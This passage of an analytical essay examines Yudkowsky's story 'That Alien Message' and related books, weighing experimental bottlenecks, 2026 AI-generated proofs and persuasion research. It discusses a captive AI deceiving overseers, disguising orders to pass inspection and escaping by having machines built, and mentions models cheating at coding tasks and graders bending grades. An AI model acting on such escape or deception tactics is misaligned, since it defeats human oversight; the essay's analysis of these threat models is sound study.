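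Amodei also expects intelligence to eventually get around some obstacles, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster ones in a dish. A critic on LessWrong thought he should have taken this further, and asked how anybody could be confident that a much more capable AI would find no way around most of the obstacles on his list. Nobody can be confident of that, but a workaround usually has to be built, and until it is ready, its builders are limited by the speed of the old equipment.

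MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar figure for technology as a whole: a century of progress in under a decade. They reason that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI's rate. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and high-energy physics to speed up less because experiments in those fields are slow or expensive.

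A tenfold speedup is tiny compared with those in the stories, but it would already make people slow overseers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. So even if the bottleneck argument is entirely right about Kelly's 2045, people could still have too little time to make decisions well.

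### Problems with no waiting at all

Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. If fast thinking has the effect the stories claim, that effect should appear first in mathematics, and it did in the autumn of 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the answer a standard method gives is as hard as solving a famous class of apparently intractable problems. Another result, known as L = BPL, shows that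 a computer with very little memory gains nothing from being able to toss coins.

*A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how much thinking one such result took. 3-SAT is the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. For more than 25 years, most specialists had assumed that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new method needs fewer steps than that for every such *c*, once *n* is large enough, and it also counts the solutions.

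An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Generating that much text as a single chain would take a little over three days at 50 tokens a second, or four hours at 981 tokens a second, the speed of the fastest service for Kimi K2.6. A fast typist would need about two months without sleep to copy it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes luck a poor explanation.

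The pace continued through November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, and researchers had treated it as a warm-up for that question since the late 1970s.

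Even here, human understanding now lags behind the proofs. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that people had so far understood hardly any of them. Moshkovitz found the proof of her conjecture so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines, and someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to read it. A captive mathematician could go on to the next theorem without waiting for people to understand the last proof.

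These results show what happens when *s* is zero but give very little evidence about how large *s* is in chemistry. They do suggest that chemistry would become like mathematics if a computer could simulate molecules exactly and with little computation, because the captive could then do its experiments in its head. Yudkowsky assumes that his humans can do this in the aliens' physics.

### How a machine learned to fold proteins

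Protein folding was a sensible example in 2008. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes, far too many to search. Yet real proteins usually fold in seconds or less.

Physicists have known the equations that govern atoms since the 1920s, but can't solve them exactly for anything as large as a nanomachine. For one of the most trusted approximations, the computing required grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of nanotechnology used this to argue that the first machines would take years of laboratory work, no matter who designed them. Someone replied that we can't infer much about how hard the problem is from how much computing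 the best current method needs. Researchers had proved that protein folding is intractable in the worst case, but that turned out not to matter much for proteins found in nature.

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Rather than solving the equations of physics, it learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive that began in 1971 with seven. If each structure had taken one researcher only a month, and many took far longer, the archive would represent about 14,000 years of work. AlphaFold also learns from the results of evolution by comparing related proteins from many species. When two links in the protein chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape.

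Yudkowsky and Kelly can both claim AlphaFold as a success. As Yudkowsky would expect, it found a pattern in public data that specialists had spent decades failing to find, but that data came from half a century of slow laboratory work, which fits Kelly's view. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have a "tiny handful" of alien physics papers, so they would have to find a similar archive on the alien Internet or work from the equations, which AlphaFold avoided.

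The parts of a working machine need the right shapes, but they also have to meet, stick to the right partners and move. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues from living cells that such machines are possible. An enzyme called ATP synthase has a rotor that a flow of protons turns, somewhat like a water wheel. Bacteria swim with a motor and a propeller, and a protein called kinesin carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells by walking. These examples show that protein machines can exist, but evolution made them by trial and error over billions of years, so they are no evidence that a designer could get one right at the first attempt.

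Results in protein design vary widely by target. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. For one viral protein, 88% of the designs worked, but none worked for TNF-alpha, a protein involved in autoimmune disease.

If a first-generation machine has 20 new parts and each has an even chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is about one in a million. At 99% per part, it rises to 82%. If the captive ordered ten versions of every part, it would have a 98% chance of getting at least one working version of each, even at the lower odds. But the alien with the vials would have to find out which versions worked before mixing them, which would take at least one more round. Yudkowsky's plot therefore depends on simulations good enough to make nearly every part reliable before it is tested. Neither AlphaFold nor the proofs of 2026 come close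 to showing that such simulations are possible.

### Laboratories that run all night

AI systems have begun to run their own laboratories, which could shorten each round. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes one such system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where researchers equipped a robot scientist called Eve with large language models and automated reasoning software. To study baker's yeast, the system started from the yeast's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. It picked questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and used them to choose what to do next. Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says that people couldn't start from so much information.

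Yeast cells divide about every hour and a half at best, and a growth experiment usually takes a day or more. If each experiment took two days, a hundred in sequence would take more than six months, whether an AI system thought about each result for a second or an afternoon. Its advantage would have to come from choosing better experiments or running more of them at once.

Robots also save time by working while people sleep. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on automated laboratories that run around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. There are 168 hours in a week, so a laboratory that never closes can do at most 4.2 times as much as one that runs for 40. The gain is smaller if the old laboratory already left cultures growing overnight. People also still have to repair the robots, as the article's title suggests.

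Across science, AI has so far helped more with thinking than with experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) describes experiments as the new bottleneck now that hypotheses are easy to produce.

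The formula predicts this even if laboratories stay as fast as they were. Take a project with six months of reading, planning and writing and six months of experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, and experiments take up 91% of that time instead of half. Speeding up the first part by another factor of a thousand would save less than three more weeks.

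The waiting helps overseers because it happens where they can see it. Orders, payments, parcels and machines in use all leave traces. If a captive needed fifty week-long rounds, its overseers would have almost a year to notice something. If it thought a hundred times faster than they did, it would also have the equivalent of nearly two years to think about each week's results and decide how the next order should look to anyone who checked.

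## Do the stories explain the advantage or assume it

Yudkowsky's humans need one round of engineering, where a real captive might need fifty, because Yudkowsky decided that their machines would work. A writer of fiction can decide that, and it is a problem only if someone uses the story to prove that such machines would work.

Logicians call this fault begging the question, which means using the conclusion of an argument as one of its premises. For example, someone might argue that no box could hold a superintelligence because a superintelligence is by definition clever enough to leave any box. A listener who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise for the same reasons. Whether a story begs the question therefore depends on what the reader doubts, and the same story can beg one question while treating another fairly.

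A thought experiment can support its conclusion without relying on the author's word. Galileo tested the belief that heavy stones fall faster than light ones by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more, so it should fall faster. This contradiction follows from the belief itself, so Galileo didn't choose the outcome. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky chooses nearly every outcome, including that elegant equations predict the rest of the grid and that the vials work as intended.

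### Four jobs for a story

A story about a fast mind can do four jobs, which need very different amounts of support:

- Make a claim vivid. Someone may accept that computers are fast and still have no feeling for what a large speed ratio would be like. Here the story only has to be clear.
- Show that something is conceivable. The reader follows the events from start to finish and finds no contradiction. This is weaker than it sounds, since people can also follow stories about time travel.
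- Break a false assumption. If someone thinks a thing could never happen, one coherent case may show that their reason is a bad one, even if the case is invented.
- Show that something is likely. An invented case can't do this alone, because the reader needs to know how often such things happen in the real world, or what would cause them.

The five claims in Yudkowsky's plot get different kinds of help from it:

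| Claim | The most the story does for it | What Yudkowsky decides |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is much faster | Makes it vivid | That the ratio is sixty billion to one |
| Little data suffices | Breaks the assumption that the limit on learning lies near human ability | That the true physics is among the theories people find |
| The recipient can decode the signal | Shows that it is conceivable | That the bits have a regular layout and no noise |
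| The mind acts as one, conceals itself and persuades | Shows that it is conceivable | That nobody defects and the aliens believe every excuse |
| Thought turns into physical power | Breaks the assumption that a mind without a body can't move matter | That untested machines work the first time |

The story doesn't show that any of the five claims is likely, though better evidence for some of them exists elsewhere. People have decoded messages from strangers, and anyone who has ordered a parcel by email has moved a physical object using only text. For a reader who believes these claims because of that evidence, the story is only a reminder of it.

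### The case for stipulating

Yudkowsky's main target is the inference from "there is a limit" to "the limit is close to what people can learn", which is invalid. The speed of light is a limit on how fast anything can travel, but it is tens of millions of times the top speed of the world's best sprinter.

Yudkowsky needs only one case in which the premise is true and the conclusion false to show that a step is invalid, and his civilisation is such a case. Its finite data limit what it can learn, but it still learns far more than we would expect while falling well short of Solomonoff induction. He can fairly give it a thousand times our share of Einsteins and ten years per frame, because the people he is answering think the limit leaves little room for any amount of extra ability.

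In a real case from history, Kepler worked out that the planets move in ellipses from the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had favoured a system in which the Sun goes round the Earth. Both men faced the same limit on what those observations could reveal, and Tycho had not come close to it.

In the comments under the essay, one reader warned others not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction, and thought the enormous speed ratio was completely unrealistic. Another answered that such stories help counter the common habit of concluding that something is false because one can't easily imagine how it could be true. The first reader agreed and said they often recommended the story, but wouldn't use it as evidence, except perhaps against someone who assumed that machines think at a human pace.

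That seems the right way to use it. But this defence shows only that the limit need not lie near human ability. It doesn't show where the limit lies for any particular data. With three frames of a falling apple, no mind can tell Newton's theory from Einstein's, so a superintelligence would do no better than we would on that question.

### Remembering the ending as a finding

Yudkowsky wrote both the physicists' predictions and the grids that confirm them, so the physicists have no track record outside the story. But readers see them proved right repeatedly over seven grids, which feels like a track record and makes the escape more believable. One sarcastic commenter guessed that people were supposed to fear AI on the strength of "a sci-fi metaphor on a web site."

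Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and wrote it up in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), a year before the alien story. He had noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people often answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films, but they treated a film as "an illustrative historical case", as if its events had happened on some other planet.

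Yudkowsky had also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. During a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody mentioned a character in one of Vinge's novels who had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional person's equipment.

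Yudkowsky's main complaint is that stories don't use probability distributions. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. A real author has to pick one and can't write "I don't know". Each choice makes the future in the story more specific and so less probable. If it takes 100 bits to single out one future, that future starts with a chance of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Yudkowsky reckons that somebody who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the roughly 98 bits of evidence they would need before the question was worth asking.

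The escape does badly by this standard. The stolen money, the gullible alien, the mailed vials and the three generations of machines make up one specific future, and Yudkowsky gives no evidence for it over the alternatives.

His argument about evidence is better because he makes it outside the plot, where he can say how sure he is. He would bet that no mind will ever come close to using its data efficiently, though "not at very extreme odds".

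Yudkowsky also thinks the worst effect of other people's fiction is that it stops readers from using their own imagination. He meant the alien story to do the opposite by giving readers a problem they would start solving themselves. The grids work that way, since he describes the patterns and lets the reader guess. But the escape takes only a few lines and gives the reader nothing to solve.

### Turning the knobs

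Dennett suggests treating a thought experiment as a device with knobs and turning each one to see whether it still produces the same intuition, a test he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Yudkowsky's story has at least three details worth varying in this way: the speed ratio, the content of the signal and the alertness of the aliens.

The first change is to lower the speed ratio to one, so that both sides live at the same pace. The aliens now send a grid every ten years of their own time, and humanity still has ten years to study each. Everything Yudkowsky says about evidence still holds. But the escape becomes much harder, because humanity's century of work on protein folding is now a century for the aliens too. To use the full half-billion years, the humans would have to deceive many thousands of generations of aliens.

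The next variation restores the speed ratio but makes the signal as random as coin tosses. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n* − 20</sup> descriptions that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. Humanity's four million bits would almost certainly contain no grid, five-dimensional space or tentacles for even a superintelligence to find.

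The plot would fail even with some signals that aren't random. If the aliens had sent half a megabyte of tax records, humanity might have worked out the layout and noticed that some numbers were the sums of others, but it would have learned hardly any physics. The physicists in the story succeed partly because the aliens happened to point a camera at moving objects.

In a final variation, the aliens are alert. They log everything humanity sends, and a second team reads the log before anyone acts on it. The early grids would be just as informative, because humanity cannot reply at that stage. But the second team would carefully read the request for Internet access and everything sent after it.

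The lesson about evidence therefore depends on one of these settings, while the escape depends on all three. A reader who is equally sure of both has probably accepted the second half of the story because the first half was convincing.

### Lem's scientists

Stanisław Lem had already published a version with a different ending. In his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists discover that a stream of neutrinos from space carries a repeating pattern, and the US government secretly gathers brilliant people in the Nevada desert to read it. Peter Hogarth, the mathematician who narrates the book, proves that the signal has a closed structure. Others treat a small part of it as a recipe and make a substance they nickname Frog Eggs. Hogarth fears that they have found a way to build a terrible weapon, but it turns out to be too inaccurate to use. Nobody can say what the signal means, what Frog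 Eggs are for, or whether anyone intended the signal as a message.

One early reader of *That Alien Message* thought halfway through that it was a synopsis of Lem's novel, and another remarked that the two had completely different outcomes.

Lem's scientists are intelligent and well funded. One difference between them and Yudkowsky's humans is their data. Lem's signal keeps repeating the same thing, while each new grid lets Yudkowsky's humans throw out theories that failed to predict it. Hogarth's colleagues never get a second message to test their readings against, so each can go on finding in the signal what their own field has taught them to look for.

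Citing the failure of Lem's scientists against Yudkowsky would also be generalising from fictional evidence, because Lem chose his ending just as freely. The two stories show only that readers can imagine clever people succeeding or failing with a signal from space. Neither story is a reason to think one outcome more likely than the other.

### A request for proof

Running a test is one way to get beyond stories, and an early reader of the essay suggested one. The test would take a version of Solomonoff induction simplified enough for a computer to run and give it a picture of bent grass or three frames of a moving ball. The reader would be surprised if the output was anything like modern physics.

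Yudkowsky replied that if you had an AI capable of playing this game, either you had already made it safe or humanity was as good as dead. "That's some expensive experimental evidence, there," he wrote. The reader answered that a proof of concept wouldn't need a full AI. They only wanted to see how powerful the limited versions were, and asked whether Yudkowsky had also told people experimenting with such search programs to stop.

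The reader was right about this. In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that a system good enough to infer physics from a few frames would also be good at pursuing goals in the world. But a system can have the first ability without the second. For example, a program that only lists equations and scores them against data has no plans and no way to carry any out.

A researcher could also test the idea behind the claim on a small scale by inventing a toy world whose laws fit in a 30-bit program. There are about two billion programs of up to 30 bits, and a computer that tried a million a second, cutting off any that ran too long, would finish in 36 minutes. The researcher could count how many bits of observation it took before the true laws ranked above the other programs, then give clever students the same data and compare. This would safely measure how far people fall short of the ideal, at least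 in toy worlds.

In a related experiment in 2026, researchers put language models into simulated worlds with altered laws. The best models sometimes found the laws but often missed them. The experiment shows that people can collect evidence on the subject without building a superintelligence. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky's reply was wrong, since no current model can do what he attributed to a superintelligence.

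If a weak system succeeds with little data, that supports Yudkowsky, but if it fails, he can say that a superintelligence would have done better. Arithmetic is harder to dismiss because it applies to every mind, and it has already ruled out confirming relativity from the apple. Yudkowsky's actual claim still holds, but it is much less impressive because a mind can consider a theory that the data don't support at all.

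### Parables at book length

Critics made a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares open their chapters with parables. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) examined the chapter on why an AI's motives would be alien. They counted about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary creatures and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but found almost no research on real systems. They conclude that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

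Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of real incidents in their online material, such as models that cheated at coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour looks human rather than alien. One commenter found the incidents weak but meaningful evidence, and had trouble trusting Barnett and colleagues, whose company, Mechanize, aims to automate all valuable work. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky and Soares also earn their living from their side of the argument.

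The critics also rely on stories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which will be just as dangerous once fully grown whether they grow quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters. But a few paragraphs earlier, they supported their own view with generations of genetically enhanced humans. That example is a fair illustration of gradual change, but it is no better as evidence than the dragons, because the enhanced humans don't exist either.

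Many reviewers disliked the parables as writing. In a Washington Post review quoted at length in Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025), Grace Byron found that there were too many of them and that they sometimes "read like gibberish". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments", and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* finds "third-rate sci-fi" in the book. Transformer's *Book Review* says that the parables often get the point across, but complains of too many assumptions with too little support.

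Two reviewers were more useful because they named the missing premise. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) examined the three chapters in which an AI takes over the world. The plot depends on AI jumping quickly from below human ability to far above it, and she found that the book mentions this jump in two sentences of the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on such a jump. Collier disagrees because, without one, people would have time to study dangerous systems before those systems could win.

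In Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, Andrew Miller says that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When he republished the review, he added that an Anthropic experiment had since given him some reason to think so. Models asked to grade transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and 3% of the time when a good grade would. The models might only have been following a learned rule against causing harm, which falls short of wanting things in general.

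*I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. It gladly recommends the book but does not find its thesis persuasive. These views are consistent, because the parables can make a claim vivid to a reader who still sees no reason to think it likely.

### What stories do to readers

Critch compared people facing AI to plants facing people in conversations with roughly thirty people, and showed about half of them the slow-motion film of a station platform. He wrote that everyone seemed more thoughtful after the comparison, but those who saw the film spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong.

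This suggests that a picture need not stop people from using their imagination, as Yudkowsky feared fiction would. But Critch chose who saw the film, judged the results himself, and asked people to think about only one direction. A reader of his post raised the important question of whether the film made people's view of the risk more accurate or merely made them more worried. Someone thinking about a frozen platform can easily forget that a fast AI would have to wait for slow machinery.

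In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with beliefs that fitted it and found fewer false notes in it. Calling the story fact or fiction generally made no difference. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) later combined dozens of studies and found that stories typically have a small but real effect. Reading a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it and 0.19 with matching attitudes, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

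Stories can also change how near a danger feels without changing opinions much. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments on science funding and on protecting satellites from hackers, in which people wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies. In both, the risk felt closer to the writers than to people who read an expert's short account of the same subject. The difference was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, enough to put the average writer above about 64% of those readers. Opinions on policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Yudkowsky also makes the reader a character by telling the later part of his story as something "we" did.

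Studies of how people's views on AI risk change have mostly used articles and talks rather than stories. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards the readers had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain part of the loss of faith. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to the alien story, that people might lose control of AI.

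Hou and colleagues also compared neutral articles that described AI in human terms with versions that didn't, and found little or no difference. Yudkowsky goes much further by casting people as the AI, so we can't tell from this result whether his readers would feel differently if a machine had the part.

The closest thing to a test of the 2025 book is a survey of its audience at Harvard. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people before and after an evening event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. Respondents chose a probability range for AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%, which overstates the change, because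 the average rose by only about 6 points and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability after the talk and none gave a lower one. They also gained the most confidence in their answers. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. The survey had no comparison group, and its co-author was the evening's speaker, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. It also measured the effect of a whole talk with questions, so it can't separate the effect of a parable from that of an argument.

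An experiment could test whether readers take only the point about limits from *That Alien Message* or also come to believe its ending is likely. One group would read the story, a second would read a plain page that makes the same point about limits, and a third would read something unrelated. All three groups would then estimate how far human scientists are from getting the most out of their data, and how likely a captive AI would be to escape by mailing vials to a stranger. If the story works as its defenders say, it should change the first estimate but not the second. If both rise, readers are treating Yudkowsky's ending as evidence.
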